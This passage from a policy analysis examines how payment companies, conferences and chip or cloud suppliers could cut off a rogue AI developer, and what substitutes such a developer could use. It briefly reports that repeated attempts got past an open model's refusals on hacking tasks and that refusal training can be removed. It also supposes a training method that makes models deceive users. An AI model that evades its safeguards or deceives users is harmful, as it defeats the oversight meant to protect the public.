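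Payment companies also share warnings, which cloud companies mostly don't. GoDaddy describes a Mastercard list called MATCH. When a processor closes a seller's account for fraud, excessive refunds or breaking card-network rules, it adds the seller to the list, which other processors check before accepting a new customer. Braintree's *Acceptable Use Policy* lets the company cut off a seller without notice and report violations to banks and card networks. Losing one account could make it much harder for a rogue developer to open another.

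### Three banks behind most spam

The best evidence that payments can be a chokepoint comes from research on spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced the spam business from the email to the bank. Between August and October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam and identified the sites selling medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. They then placed more than 100 orders with prepaid Visa cards, using a different card for each order so they could see which bank received the money.

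In a study of goods advertised by spam, the 76 test purchases with payment records went through 13 banks. Three of those banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised. The 95% figure weights each seller by the amount of spam promoting it, so it isn't a share of revenue. It also assumes that all sites in a sales network used the same bank, which held in the test purchases with two exceptions.

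Other parts of the business were concentrated too. A single Russian company, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised web domains. But a spammer could buy a new domain for under a dollar and rent a new server on demand, whereas getting a new merchant account took days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse card payments to the banks serving spammers, because the American banks could update a blacklist faster than a seller could find a new bank.

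Brand owners soon tried a variation of this idea. They bought goods from illegal sites to identify the sellers' accounts, then complained to the card networks. The networks pressed the acquiring banks to act. Visa helped by classifying online pharmacies as high risk in June 2011 and raising its fines. McCoy and colleagues studied 40 sales networks over two years and recorded what happened to their next test purchase after an account stopped working.

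| Result of the next purchase | Accounts with no complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Paid through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually got the seller's account removed within 30 days, but most sellers found another bank. They were hardly more likely to stop taking payments than sellers who had lost accounts for other reasons. Complaints about software sellers were more effective, with all later purchases failing after six of the 16, compared with four of the 32 about pharmacies. These numbers are small, but one large software company had complained about every network selling its products and about each new account they opened. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon reported that all the software networks had closed. The pharmacy complaints were less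 thorough, and the pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable.

Two software piracy networks kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products while continuing to pirate other companies' products. An AI developer might likewise keep its bank by fixing only the fault the bank had heard about.

Sellers also disguised their business. In 2010 nearly 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct code for the type of goods. By mid-2012, after Visa's crackdown, close to 70% carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One software network sent payments through a Spanish car-rental agency. Some pharmacies tried to screen out investigators by demanding identity documents from new customers, but this drove away real buyers too, and one marketer reported that only about 10% of orders went through. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* later described processors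 that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

Sellers tried to replace card payments, by all accounts without success. Pharmacies turned to Western Union, bank transfers and cash on delivery, and software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin. Customers had little reason to learn an unfamiliar payment method when they could buy the same pills elsewhere with a card.

### WikiLeaks

In December 2010, PayPal, Visa, Mastercard, Bank of America and Western Union stopped handling donations to the publisher WikiLeaks after it began releasing secret American diplomatic cables. American officials had pressed companies to cut WikiLeaks off, although no court had found that it broke the law. Freedom of the Press Foundation called the episode an end run around the First Amendment. Courts may limit that kind of official pressure.

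The Wau Holland Foundation, a German charity that collected money for WikiLeaks, received more than €1.3 million in 2010, €139,400 in 2011 and almost €69,000 in 2012, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *WikiLeaks donations barely enough to keep servers running*. WikiLeaks blamed the blockade for a 95% loss, which matches the fall from 2010 to 2012. But 2010 was exceptional, with €103,000 arriving through PayPal in the first four days of December and another €400,000 by bank transfer that month, according to Deseret News' *German foundation paid WikiLeaks 585,000 in 2010*. Without those donations, the 2010 total would have been about €800,000, and the 2011 total would still have been 83% lower. Public interest would probably have faded anyway, so nobody can say how much of the fall the blockade caused.

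The blockade didn't stop WikiLeaks from publishing. In 2012 WikiLeaks spent about €392,000, mostly from reserves, and released material from more than two million Syrian emails, but by the end of that year its cash reserves had fallen from over $1 million to under $1,000. Card payments resumed through a French company in July 2012, and Freedom of the Press Foundation began accepting donations on WikiLeaks' behalf. Bitcoin donations eventually became valuable. The Washington Times (2017) counted 4,041 bitcoins sent to WikiLeaks since June 2011 and valued them at about $69 million, but for most of that period a bitcoin was worth a small fraction of its December 2017 price.

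### Civitai and the models that moved

Civitai is an American site where people share image-generating models and pay to make pictures with them. Many of the models are small add-on files that let a larger model reproduce a particular face or style. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, surveyed 221,304 of the site's files and found that 33,804, or about 15%, imitated real people. A few users uploaded much of this material. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found 2,804 people who had uploaded models labelled "celebrity", one of whom had uploaded 975.

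In spring 2025 payment companies pressed the AI site Civitai to change its rules. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, Civitai banned depictions of incest and several other kinds of content, stopped creators from earning money from the likenesses of real people and made models depicting them harder to find. Its card processor still left on May 22. Civitai said in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* that the processor left because it was uneasy about AI sites that allow adult content, even when that content is legal and moderated.

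Civitai kept the new rules because specialist processors wouldn't negotiate without them. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site banned all models of real people the same month, citing payment pressure and new laws. So the payment companies influenced Civitai most through the accounts it hoped to open. Tensor.Art, a similar site, then restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

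The cut-off itself did less immediate damage. Civitai said it had enough money in reserve to last for months. It used its few days' notice to sell annual memberships while it could still take card payments, and planned to accept cryptocurrency within days and American bank transfers the following week.

Users had also begun saving the banned models. Civitai deleted at least 50,000, and within two months, by July, more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. More may have survived elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that volunteers uploaded them in batches under names such as "Test model", and a separate website matched each deleted model to its new copy. People could not find the copies by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name, which probably deterred casual users more than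 determined ones.

Hosting sites have trouble deciding what to remove because a model is both a file and a tool that people can use in many ways. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes hosts' main responses, including automated screening, licences that forbid certain uses and restrictions on who can download a model. Hosts can also apply their rules inconsistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found that Hugging Face removed models that made China's president appear to sing but left similar ones of President Biden.

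Some dangerous uses are easy to test for, however. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics gave the models behind Hugging Face's most prominent image-editing apps an artificial picture of a person and a one-line request to undress the person. Seven of the top nine complied, although the site's policy forbids such images of real people without their consent. Only 3% of nearly 500 apps showed any sign of checking what they produced, and none checked what users asked for, according to a letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). A week later, AI Forensics built a prototype that found offending apps automatically. A host could run similar tests for other dangerous abilities, but judging whether a model's answer helps with a weapon is harder than checking whether a picture shows a naked person.

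### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for fake pornography of real people, closed in early May 2025. A notice on its homepage said that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently and that the site could not continue because of lost data (NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025)). Nobody has publicly identified the provider or its reasons. Congress had just passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to post such images, but CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down* could not establish whether the closure was related to the law.

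Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, used a method called synthetic control to measure what happened on three other sites, two of which they left unnamed. For each site, they combined its other pornographic sections into a weighted average that had tracked the deepfake section before the vote and the closure. They treated any later difference between this average and the deepfake section as the combined effect of both events.

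| Section | Weekly posts above the expected level |
|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 |
| Site B, AI-generated images | 103 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 |

Site A also gained 111 more new or returning contributors a week than expected. The 4chan result is less reliable because the site had been offline for much of late April and only nine other sections were available for comparison. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's requests section, 86% were requests for fake sexual images, often of private individuals such as classmates and colleagues.

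The closure didn't suppress the activity, but the increase was too large to consist only of people leaving MrDeepfakes. That site had collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Site A's activity had also begun to rise in mid-March, before the vote and the closure. Image generators improved throughout 2025, which would have increased deepfake posts more than other pornography, and the comparison sections could not account for that. Deepfake expert Henry Ajder told CBS News that the users would find another site, but a smaller and less prominent one. The study counted posts and contributors rather than viewers, so it can't show whether fewer people saw the images.

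### Which developers depend on these firms

These refusals most affect companies that sell to the public. A company that earns its money from subscriptions to an AI companion phone app needs a store to list the app and a bank to take payments, and its customers can easily switch to a competitor that still has both. A card network could require such a company to show evidence of safety testing, much as Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies, and every acquiring bank would then have a reason to check.

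A laboratory funded by investors can lose its card payments without running short of cash for years. One that sells to large companies or governments can invoice them and accept bank transfers, and its customers don't need an app store. Cutting off card payments would hardly affect DeepSeek's research, because its founder's hedge fund pays for it. Grok's maker is now part of SpaceX, which could fund the chatbot with revenue from rockets and satellites.

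An anonymous group that gives its models away doesn't need a bank account. A hosting site can still delay the group by refusing the first upload, before anyone else has a copy.

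## Exclusion from conferences and journals

A laboratory can run and sell its models without the approval of any conference or journal, but its researchers may still care about the expert review, prestige, job offers and contact with peers that these venues offer.

### What a venue can withhold

NeurIPS is one of the three most prestigious machine-learning conferences, along with ICML and ICLR. It received 21,575 papers for its 2025 meeting and accepted 5,290, about a quarter (NeurIPS, 2025). Because most papers are rejected, employers and universities treat acceptance as a sign of quality. Companies also recruit there, according to Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

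But a venue that rejects a paper cannot stop people from reading it. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook includes a format for papers that authors post online themselves. Google researchers posted their paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, six months before they presented it at NeurIPS in December 2017. DeepSeek released its R1 model and a paper describing it in January 2025. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper that September, after developers had been using the model for eight months.

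Some leading laboratories already withhold their most important results. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and hardware, citing competition and safety. A publication ban would affect such a laboratory mainly through its staff, since researchers who want an academic reputation might leave for an employer whose staff can publish at NeurIPS.

### The NeurIPS handbook of March 2026

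On March 23, 2026, the Californian foundation that runs NeurIPS released a handbook for the December conference. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) explains that the foundation said in the handbook that American law prevented it from accepting work from sanctioned institutions, and linked to a search tool run by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The tool covers several lists with different legal effects. The strictest is the list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), with whom Americans may do almost no business. But the tool also includes a separate list of Chinese technology companies, such as Huawei and SenseTime, that Americans may not invest in but whose papers they may review. Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS had previously turned away only SDNs.

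詹 (2026), in *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!*, reports that the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, responded on March 25 by asking all Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. The CCF also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues, which Chinese universities use when deciding on promotions.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, followed on March 27. It stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS and said papers from the 2026 conference would not count as qualifying work for its programmes. To protect authors, it promised to recognise the influence of those papers if a Chinese society evaluated them.

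Some reviewers withdrew too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no ties to a listed institution, announced on March 26 that she would not referee for NeurIPS that year. The Wire China reported that some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee the review process.

Soon after CAST's statement, NeurIPS apologised and limited the rule to SDNs. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never intended to go further than its legal obligations. The timing suggests that the boycott at least hurried the correction, but may not have been the only cause, because the first version was stricter than the law required and researchers outside China had also complained.

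NeurIPS's corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, still treats peer review, editing and publishing as services that the foundation may not provide to an SDN or to anyone it reasonably believes is affiliated with one. It also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department rather than the Treasury. If a conference struggles to apply an official list, it would find it even harder to judge a disputed safety breach with no list to consult.

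### How much the conference depends on China

The Wire China reports that China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS 2025, and that Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. At ICLR 2026, Chinese institutions made up about 40% of author affiliations on poster papers and 30% on the few papers selected for talks (AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026)).

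Conferences rely on the researchers who submit papers to review them as well. NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025, roughly one for each submission, so if every paper needs four reviews, each reviewer writes about four. If 40% of the reviewers refuse but the number of papers stays the same, the rest must write between six and seven each, without pay. If the boycotters also withdraw their papers, the workload returns to about four, but the conference is 40% smaller. The CCF had asked its members to do both. As with Antigua and the United States, the party that imposed the exclusion was the more dependent of the two.

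After the apology, CAST still refused to count NeurIPS papers, and one Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues would stay away for fear of seeming "politically incorrect". The threat of exclusion lasted only four days, but it gave China another reason to build its own venues, and national scientific bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how they could become more competitive.

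Even so, some Chinese researchers stayed involved in the conference. Its organising committee includes people from Peking University and Ant Group, and 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) names Liu Tie-Yan as the first invited speaker from a university or institute in China. NeurIPS (2026) also reported a significant increase in workshop proposals, to 477, though that total doesn't show how many came from China.

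The case of IJCAI, a general AI conference, suggests that the Chinese societies have limited influence over where researchers send their work. The CCF had downgraded IJCAI from its A category to B. Chinese researchers still sent it more than 4,000 papers in 2026, over 60% of the total, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. However, a downgrade is milder than a boycott with a loss of funding, so NeurIPS faced a greater risk.

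The NeurIPS rule enforced sanctions law and, like the American rule on remote access to chips, had no safety criteria. Banning a single laboratory for a documented safety breach would harm a conference far less than banning dozens of institutions, but the harm would grow if the government or scientific societies of the laboratory's country treated the ban as an attack on the country.

### Huawei's reviewers and Iran's authors

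The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional body, had a similar dispute in May 2019. After the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its export blacklist, the IEEE told its journals that the company's employees could no longer review or edit papers, although they could still submit their own. Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, resigned from IEEE editorial boards in protest, and Chinese societies objected. The IEEE lifted the restriction in early June, days after it became public. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) attributes the reversal to Chinese opposition, while the IEEE said that the Commerce Department had clarified the rules.

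Both explanations could be true, since the protests gave the IEEE a reason to seek clarification quickly. A government decision had also helped its journals in 2004, when OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required them to get permission to edit papers from Iran, Cuba and other embargoed countries. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should likewise have said whether it had asked for an exemption.

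A conference or journal enforcing its own safety rule could not ask OFAC for an exemption or say that the law required its decision. It would have to defend the decision itself. The NeurIPS organising committee includes employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia, so people could suspect it of bias for the same reasons they might suspect a cloud company that judges a competitor.

### The boycott after the First World War

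Scientists imposed a much longer exclusion on Germany and its allies after the First World War. Ninety-three prominent Germans, including many scientists, had signed a manifesto in October 1914 denying that German troops had committed atrocities in Belgium. Scientists from the Allied countries founded the International Research Council in 1919 and kept the Central Powers out. The boycott also barred German scientists from many international conferences. The council dropped its restriction in 1926, but the German academies refused to join.

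*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) estimated how much this separation harmed research. It defined frontier research as the most cited 1% of papers in one version and the most cited 3% in another. The study used citations from before the war to identify which scientists had relied on frontier research from abroad and which on work from their own country, then compared how the two groups' productivity changed after 1914. The war disrupted everyone's work, but losing contact with foreign science should have done more harm to those who had depended on it.

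After 1914, scientists cited less recent foreign research, and the titles of papers from the opposing camps became less alike. Scientists who had relied on foreign frontier work published fewer papers in leading journals and produced less Nobel-nominated research. They also introduced fewer new scientific words, including words that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. The most prolific scientists suffered the largest absolute losses.

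American and British chemists, who were not excluded, were also worse off if they had depended on German work. The study cannot separate the effects of the boycott from those of the war, because fighting had interrupted journal deliveries and travel for years before the boycott began. AI researchers would lose less from a similar ban today, since an excluded laboratory can read new papers online on the day they appear.

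The boycott is also a poor example of enforcing ethical conduct. It punished scientists, including some who had opposed the war, for their nationality. Neutral countries did not have to take part, and in 1919 the Swedish academy awarded the 1918 Nobel Prize in Chemistry to Fritz Haber, who had directed Germany's use of poison gas.

### KAIST and autonomous weapons

A threatened boycott of the South Korean university KAIST in 2018 was much closer to AI safety. KAIST had opened a research centre with Hanwha Systems, an arms company, and press reports said it would work on autonomous weapons. On April 4 more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from about 30 countries, organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or contribute to its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop weapons "lacking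 meaningful human control".

KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, made that promise almost immediately and said that the university had never planned such weapons. The researchers called off the boycott within a week. They had asked for something specific that KAIST could grant without closing the centre, and a university needs foreign visitors and partners more than a company does.

The boycott led to a public promise, which is easier to obtain than a change in research. If Shin's account was accurate, the boycott prevented nothing, although the promise made it more embarrassing for KAIST to start such work later. The researchers had no right to inspect the centre. A developer facing a similar threat could promise to run a missing safety test, and outsiders would need access to the results to know whether it had run the test.

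### Refusing the research instead of the laboratory

Journals can also refuse one kind of work while leaving its authors free to publish on other subjects. In 2011 a group of doctors and ethicists called for a boycott of Chinese transplant research because Chinese hospitals had taken many organs from executed prisoners, who could not give free consent. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* announced in 2012 that it would consider papers on human transplants only if the authors gave assurances about consent.

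Journals as a whole enforced such standards badly. *Compliance with ethical standards in the reporting of donor sources* (Rogers et al., 2019) examined 445 papers on transplants in China, covering 85,477 operations. Only 33 papers reported whether the organs had come from executed prisoners, and only six reported that the donors had consented. But 73% mentioned approval from an ethics committee, so authors had met the formal requirement without disclosing where the organs came from or whether the donors had consented. In 19 papers, authors stated that no prisoners' organs were used, yet these papers included 2,688 transplants from before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor programme.

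Journals retracted more than a dozen of the papers that year. In 2022 the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation stopped accepting any research involving organs from donors in China because it did not trust assurances of consent. This closed the loophole but also excluded surgeons who had obtained proper consent. China had said it would stop using prisoners' organs from 2015. Researchers dispute whether it did, and nobody has shown how much the journals contributed to China's decision.

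Under its code of ethics, NeurIPS already refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and asks authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. If authors violate the code, the conference can revoke their publication, share their names with other conferences or tell their employers. Its ethics reviewers (641 in 2025) judge only submitted papers, not everything else the authors' employers do. A developer could therefore release a dangerous model and still present an unrelated paper on mathematics.

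### What isolation does to safety

A common objection to scientific boycotts is that they cut off the contact through which researchers learn about dangers. For example, a laboratory might notice that a popular training method makes its models deceive users. It might take months to write a paper about the problem, or never publish one, but an employee could mention the problem to a competitor's researcher at a workshop. A competitor excluded from the conference may never hear about it.

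Contact between Chinese and American researchers is already declining. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that joint AI research by the two countries peaked in 2019, The Wire China reports. Mengye Ren, a communications chair for NeurIPS in 2025, told the publication that people now worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Conferences are only partly responsible for this caution, since visa restrictions and investigations of Chinese scientists also contributed. But a ban can discourage contact that it doesn't forbid, because researchers who are unsure what it covers may avoid the other country altogether.

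Conference conversations also help a reckless laboratory recruit staff and train stronger models. If its managers already know about a danger and have chosen to ignore it, another safety talk is unlikely to change their minds. The objection to exclusion is more persuasive when the laboratory is careless through ignorance, or when its own employees disagree with the managers. Those employees may be the first to warn outsiders, and excluding everyone who works there would make that harder.

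A conference could avoid some of this harm by refusing the company's sponsorship, recruiting stand and papers about the offending model, while still admitting its researchers and their safety work. Anthropic made a similar exception for safety evaluations when it cut off OpenAI's access to its models. The penalty would be weaker than a full ban, since the company could still recruit online and its staff could still build their reputations at the conference.

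## What an excluded developer can use instead

A developer that loses a supplier can try to get the same service under another identity or through a middleman, as buyers of smuggled chips and people who used fraudulent accounts to distill models have done. It can also switch to a substitute, such as a free model it downloads or Chinese chips it rents. Better customer checks help against disguised purchases, but they don't stop a developer from switching. If it does switch, the effect of the cut-off depends on how good the substitutes are, what they cost and how far behind they leave the developer.

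### Open-weight models

A company that loses API access to Claude or GPT can run an open-weight model on any suitable machines. As of early December 2026, the most capable is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When it was announced in October, it scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

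Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the date each open model's weights became public with the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the gap was 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A developer whose customers won't accept a Chinese model would therefore be about six months behind instead of three. Closed laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier with models they didn't release.

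Other evaluators found longer lags, especially in cybersecurity. In October, Barry measured a cyber lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put GLM-5.3's predecessor four to seven months behind (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the US frontier by about eight months overall (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

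The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Results also vary by task. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 beat the best American models at designing web pages in July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the latest closed models at hacking. An excluded developer would probably lose little by switching to an open model if it made AI companions, but more if it needed help with security research.

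Open models are often cheaper. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. Running one of the largest open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, privately would cost about $35,000 a month. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page. At one byte each, they fill the memory of 20 H200 chips, so a developer would in practice rent three servers of eight chips, at $2 per chip-hour. A developer that can accept lagging further behind the best models needs no cloud company. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the best models within a year.

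Nobody can recall these models once people have downloaded them. AISI explains that publishers also can no longer monitor or ban users, and that users can often remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, but a few repeated attempts got around the refusals. The models are capable enough for these weak safeguards to matter. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

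An excluded developer depends on others continuing to publish new weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew by 29 days in the 29 days after its release, and every open model's lag would grow at that rate if all publishers stopped. There is little sign that they will. The US government considered a ban during the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The gap between open and closed models might instead widen for technical reasons. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their many users, which publishers seldom receive when others run their models.

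### Chips and clouds outside the coalition

Huawei is the main alternative to Nvidia for a developer that American suppliers refuse. Its Ascend 910C, which went into mass production in 2025, performs about 0.8 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, roughly four-fifths as many as Nvidia's H200 and a third as many as the newer B200. Huawei compensates by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them and outperforms a 72-chip Nvidia rack of the same period, but uses more than twice as much electricity per operation.

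These chips can train large models. In 2025 Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reported 30% utilisation. At that utilisation, a developer would need about 54,000 of the 910C to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, compared with the 32,000 H200s in the earlier calculation. Huawei said Pangu performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1, which had come out less than four months earlier. Raschka places R1 130 days behind the leading closed models, so adding the two lags puts Pangu about eight months behind them. That estimate may be too optimistic for other companies, since Huawei evaluated its own model and knows its own chips best. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's.

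Supply is a tighter limit than performance. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Even if Huawei met that target, its output that year would equal about 480,000 H100s, or one-fourth of what Broadcom shipped to Google in the third quarter alone.

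Developers can rent Ascend chips from Huawei's cloud, and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu also run large clouds in China. All four serve a home market short of computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A foreign developer would have to outbid Chinese laboratories for large clusters.

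An American developer would also take a legal risk, because the US Commerce Department warned companies in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could violate American export controls. If a leading American laboratory moved its training to a Huawei data centre, the US government would probably find grounds to stop it, and the laboratory would then no longer be a rogue developer in the sense used here. Chinese clouds are a realistic substitute mainly for Chinese developers and for others that need only a few chips.

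Some other countries want AI companies enough to accept one that American suppliers had refused, but most of them depend on the same suppliers. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building very large data centres, mainly with Nvidia chips that need American licences. Before Microsoft invested in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Huawei's equipment from its systems. Malaysia was similarly cautious in May 2025. A deputy minister announced a national project using 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, and the government withdrew the statement a day later. These countries could easily host a small developer running an open model, but they would risk their own supply of chips by hosting a rogue developer's largest training runs.

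### Training spread over many small sites

A developer that can't assemble one large cluster might combine many small ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies linking their own data centres from groups of contributors pooling machines over the internet. The companies have the easier task. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. But that requires dedicated fibre connections and a great many chips, which few excluded developers would have.

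Training a model means adjusting its parameters over many steps. At each step, every group of chips uses its share of the data to compute how the parameters should change, and the groups then combine their results. This exchange takes moments inside a data centre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for a model the size of DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, one exchange over a typical home connection would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

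Developers have found ways to exchange much less data. In a method called DiLoCo, each group takes up to several hundred training steps alone before combining its results with the others. Groups can also send only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits, and save the remainder for a later exchange. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Covenant-72B*. Their contributors exchanged results every 30 steps and compressed each message more than 146-fold, together cutting traffic by a factor of over 4,000.

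Contributors to Covenant-72B could join or leave at any time, so a program tested whether each contribution improved the model before including it. Without this test, contributors could have sent junk or copied others' work and still collected the reward for taking part. *Agora* (2026) describes another open training run, Pluralis-8B, which divided the model among 330 contributors so that home computers with little memory could take part.

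| Run | Parameters | Machines | Approximate compute | Share of a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s at 14 sites | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | About 20 groups of eight B200s | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 1/210 |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer chips | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 1/3,900 |

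The last two compute figures use the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Pluralis-8B took 40 days to train, and at that rate the same network would need more than 400 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Covenant-72B scored about as well on standard tests as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was then nearly three years old. On a broad test of knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% and Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%. *ImportAI 449* judged that users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024.

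Splitting the work also wastes computing power. Training Pluralis-8B was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one place. In DiLoCo experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight hurt results as much as cutting the compute by a third, and a simple extrapolation implies that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing for the same result. Epoch AI considers the technical problems solvable but doubts that decentralized projects can gather enough chips. These projects have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest training runs, but they started from almost nothing. Based on the biggest volunteer computing project and Bitcoin's network, Epoch AI thinks they could still grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but expects that they won't catch up with the leading developers this decade.

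A developer with money would do better to rent medium-sized clusters from several small cloud companies than to recruit strangers. If the DiLoCo results hold for much larger models, a run that needs 32,000 chips in one place would need 48,000 when split across eight clusters of 6,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that would raise the cost of a 90-day run from $138 million to $207 million. Far more companies can supply 6,000 chips than 32,000, so this option would weaken deterrence considerably. The run would still be hard to hide, because each provider would supply about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the European threshold, and could notice it without sharing records with the others.

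The internet projects still depend on suppliers too. Covenant-72B needed Nvidia's B200 chips, and its contributors exchanged results through storage accounts at Cloudflare, the company that dropped Kiwi Farms. The project rewarded contributors through a blockchain network called Bittensor. The company behind the model later left Bittensor, accusing one of the network's founders of taking control, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*.

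### Falling compute requirements

Time also works as a substitute, because better training methods reduce the computing power that a given ability requires. If a cut-off leaves a developer with 1/*k* of the compute it needs, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the developer has to wait

*t* = ln *k* / ln *r* years.

If the compute needed for a given performance falls to a third each year, as assumed in the earlier chip estimates, a developer with a tenth of the compute it needs would have enough after 2.1 years. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI found, using more than 200 evaluations of language models, that the compute needed had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

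| Time for the requirement to halve | Annual fall | Wait after losing 90% of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.4 years |

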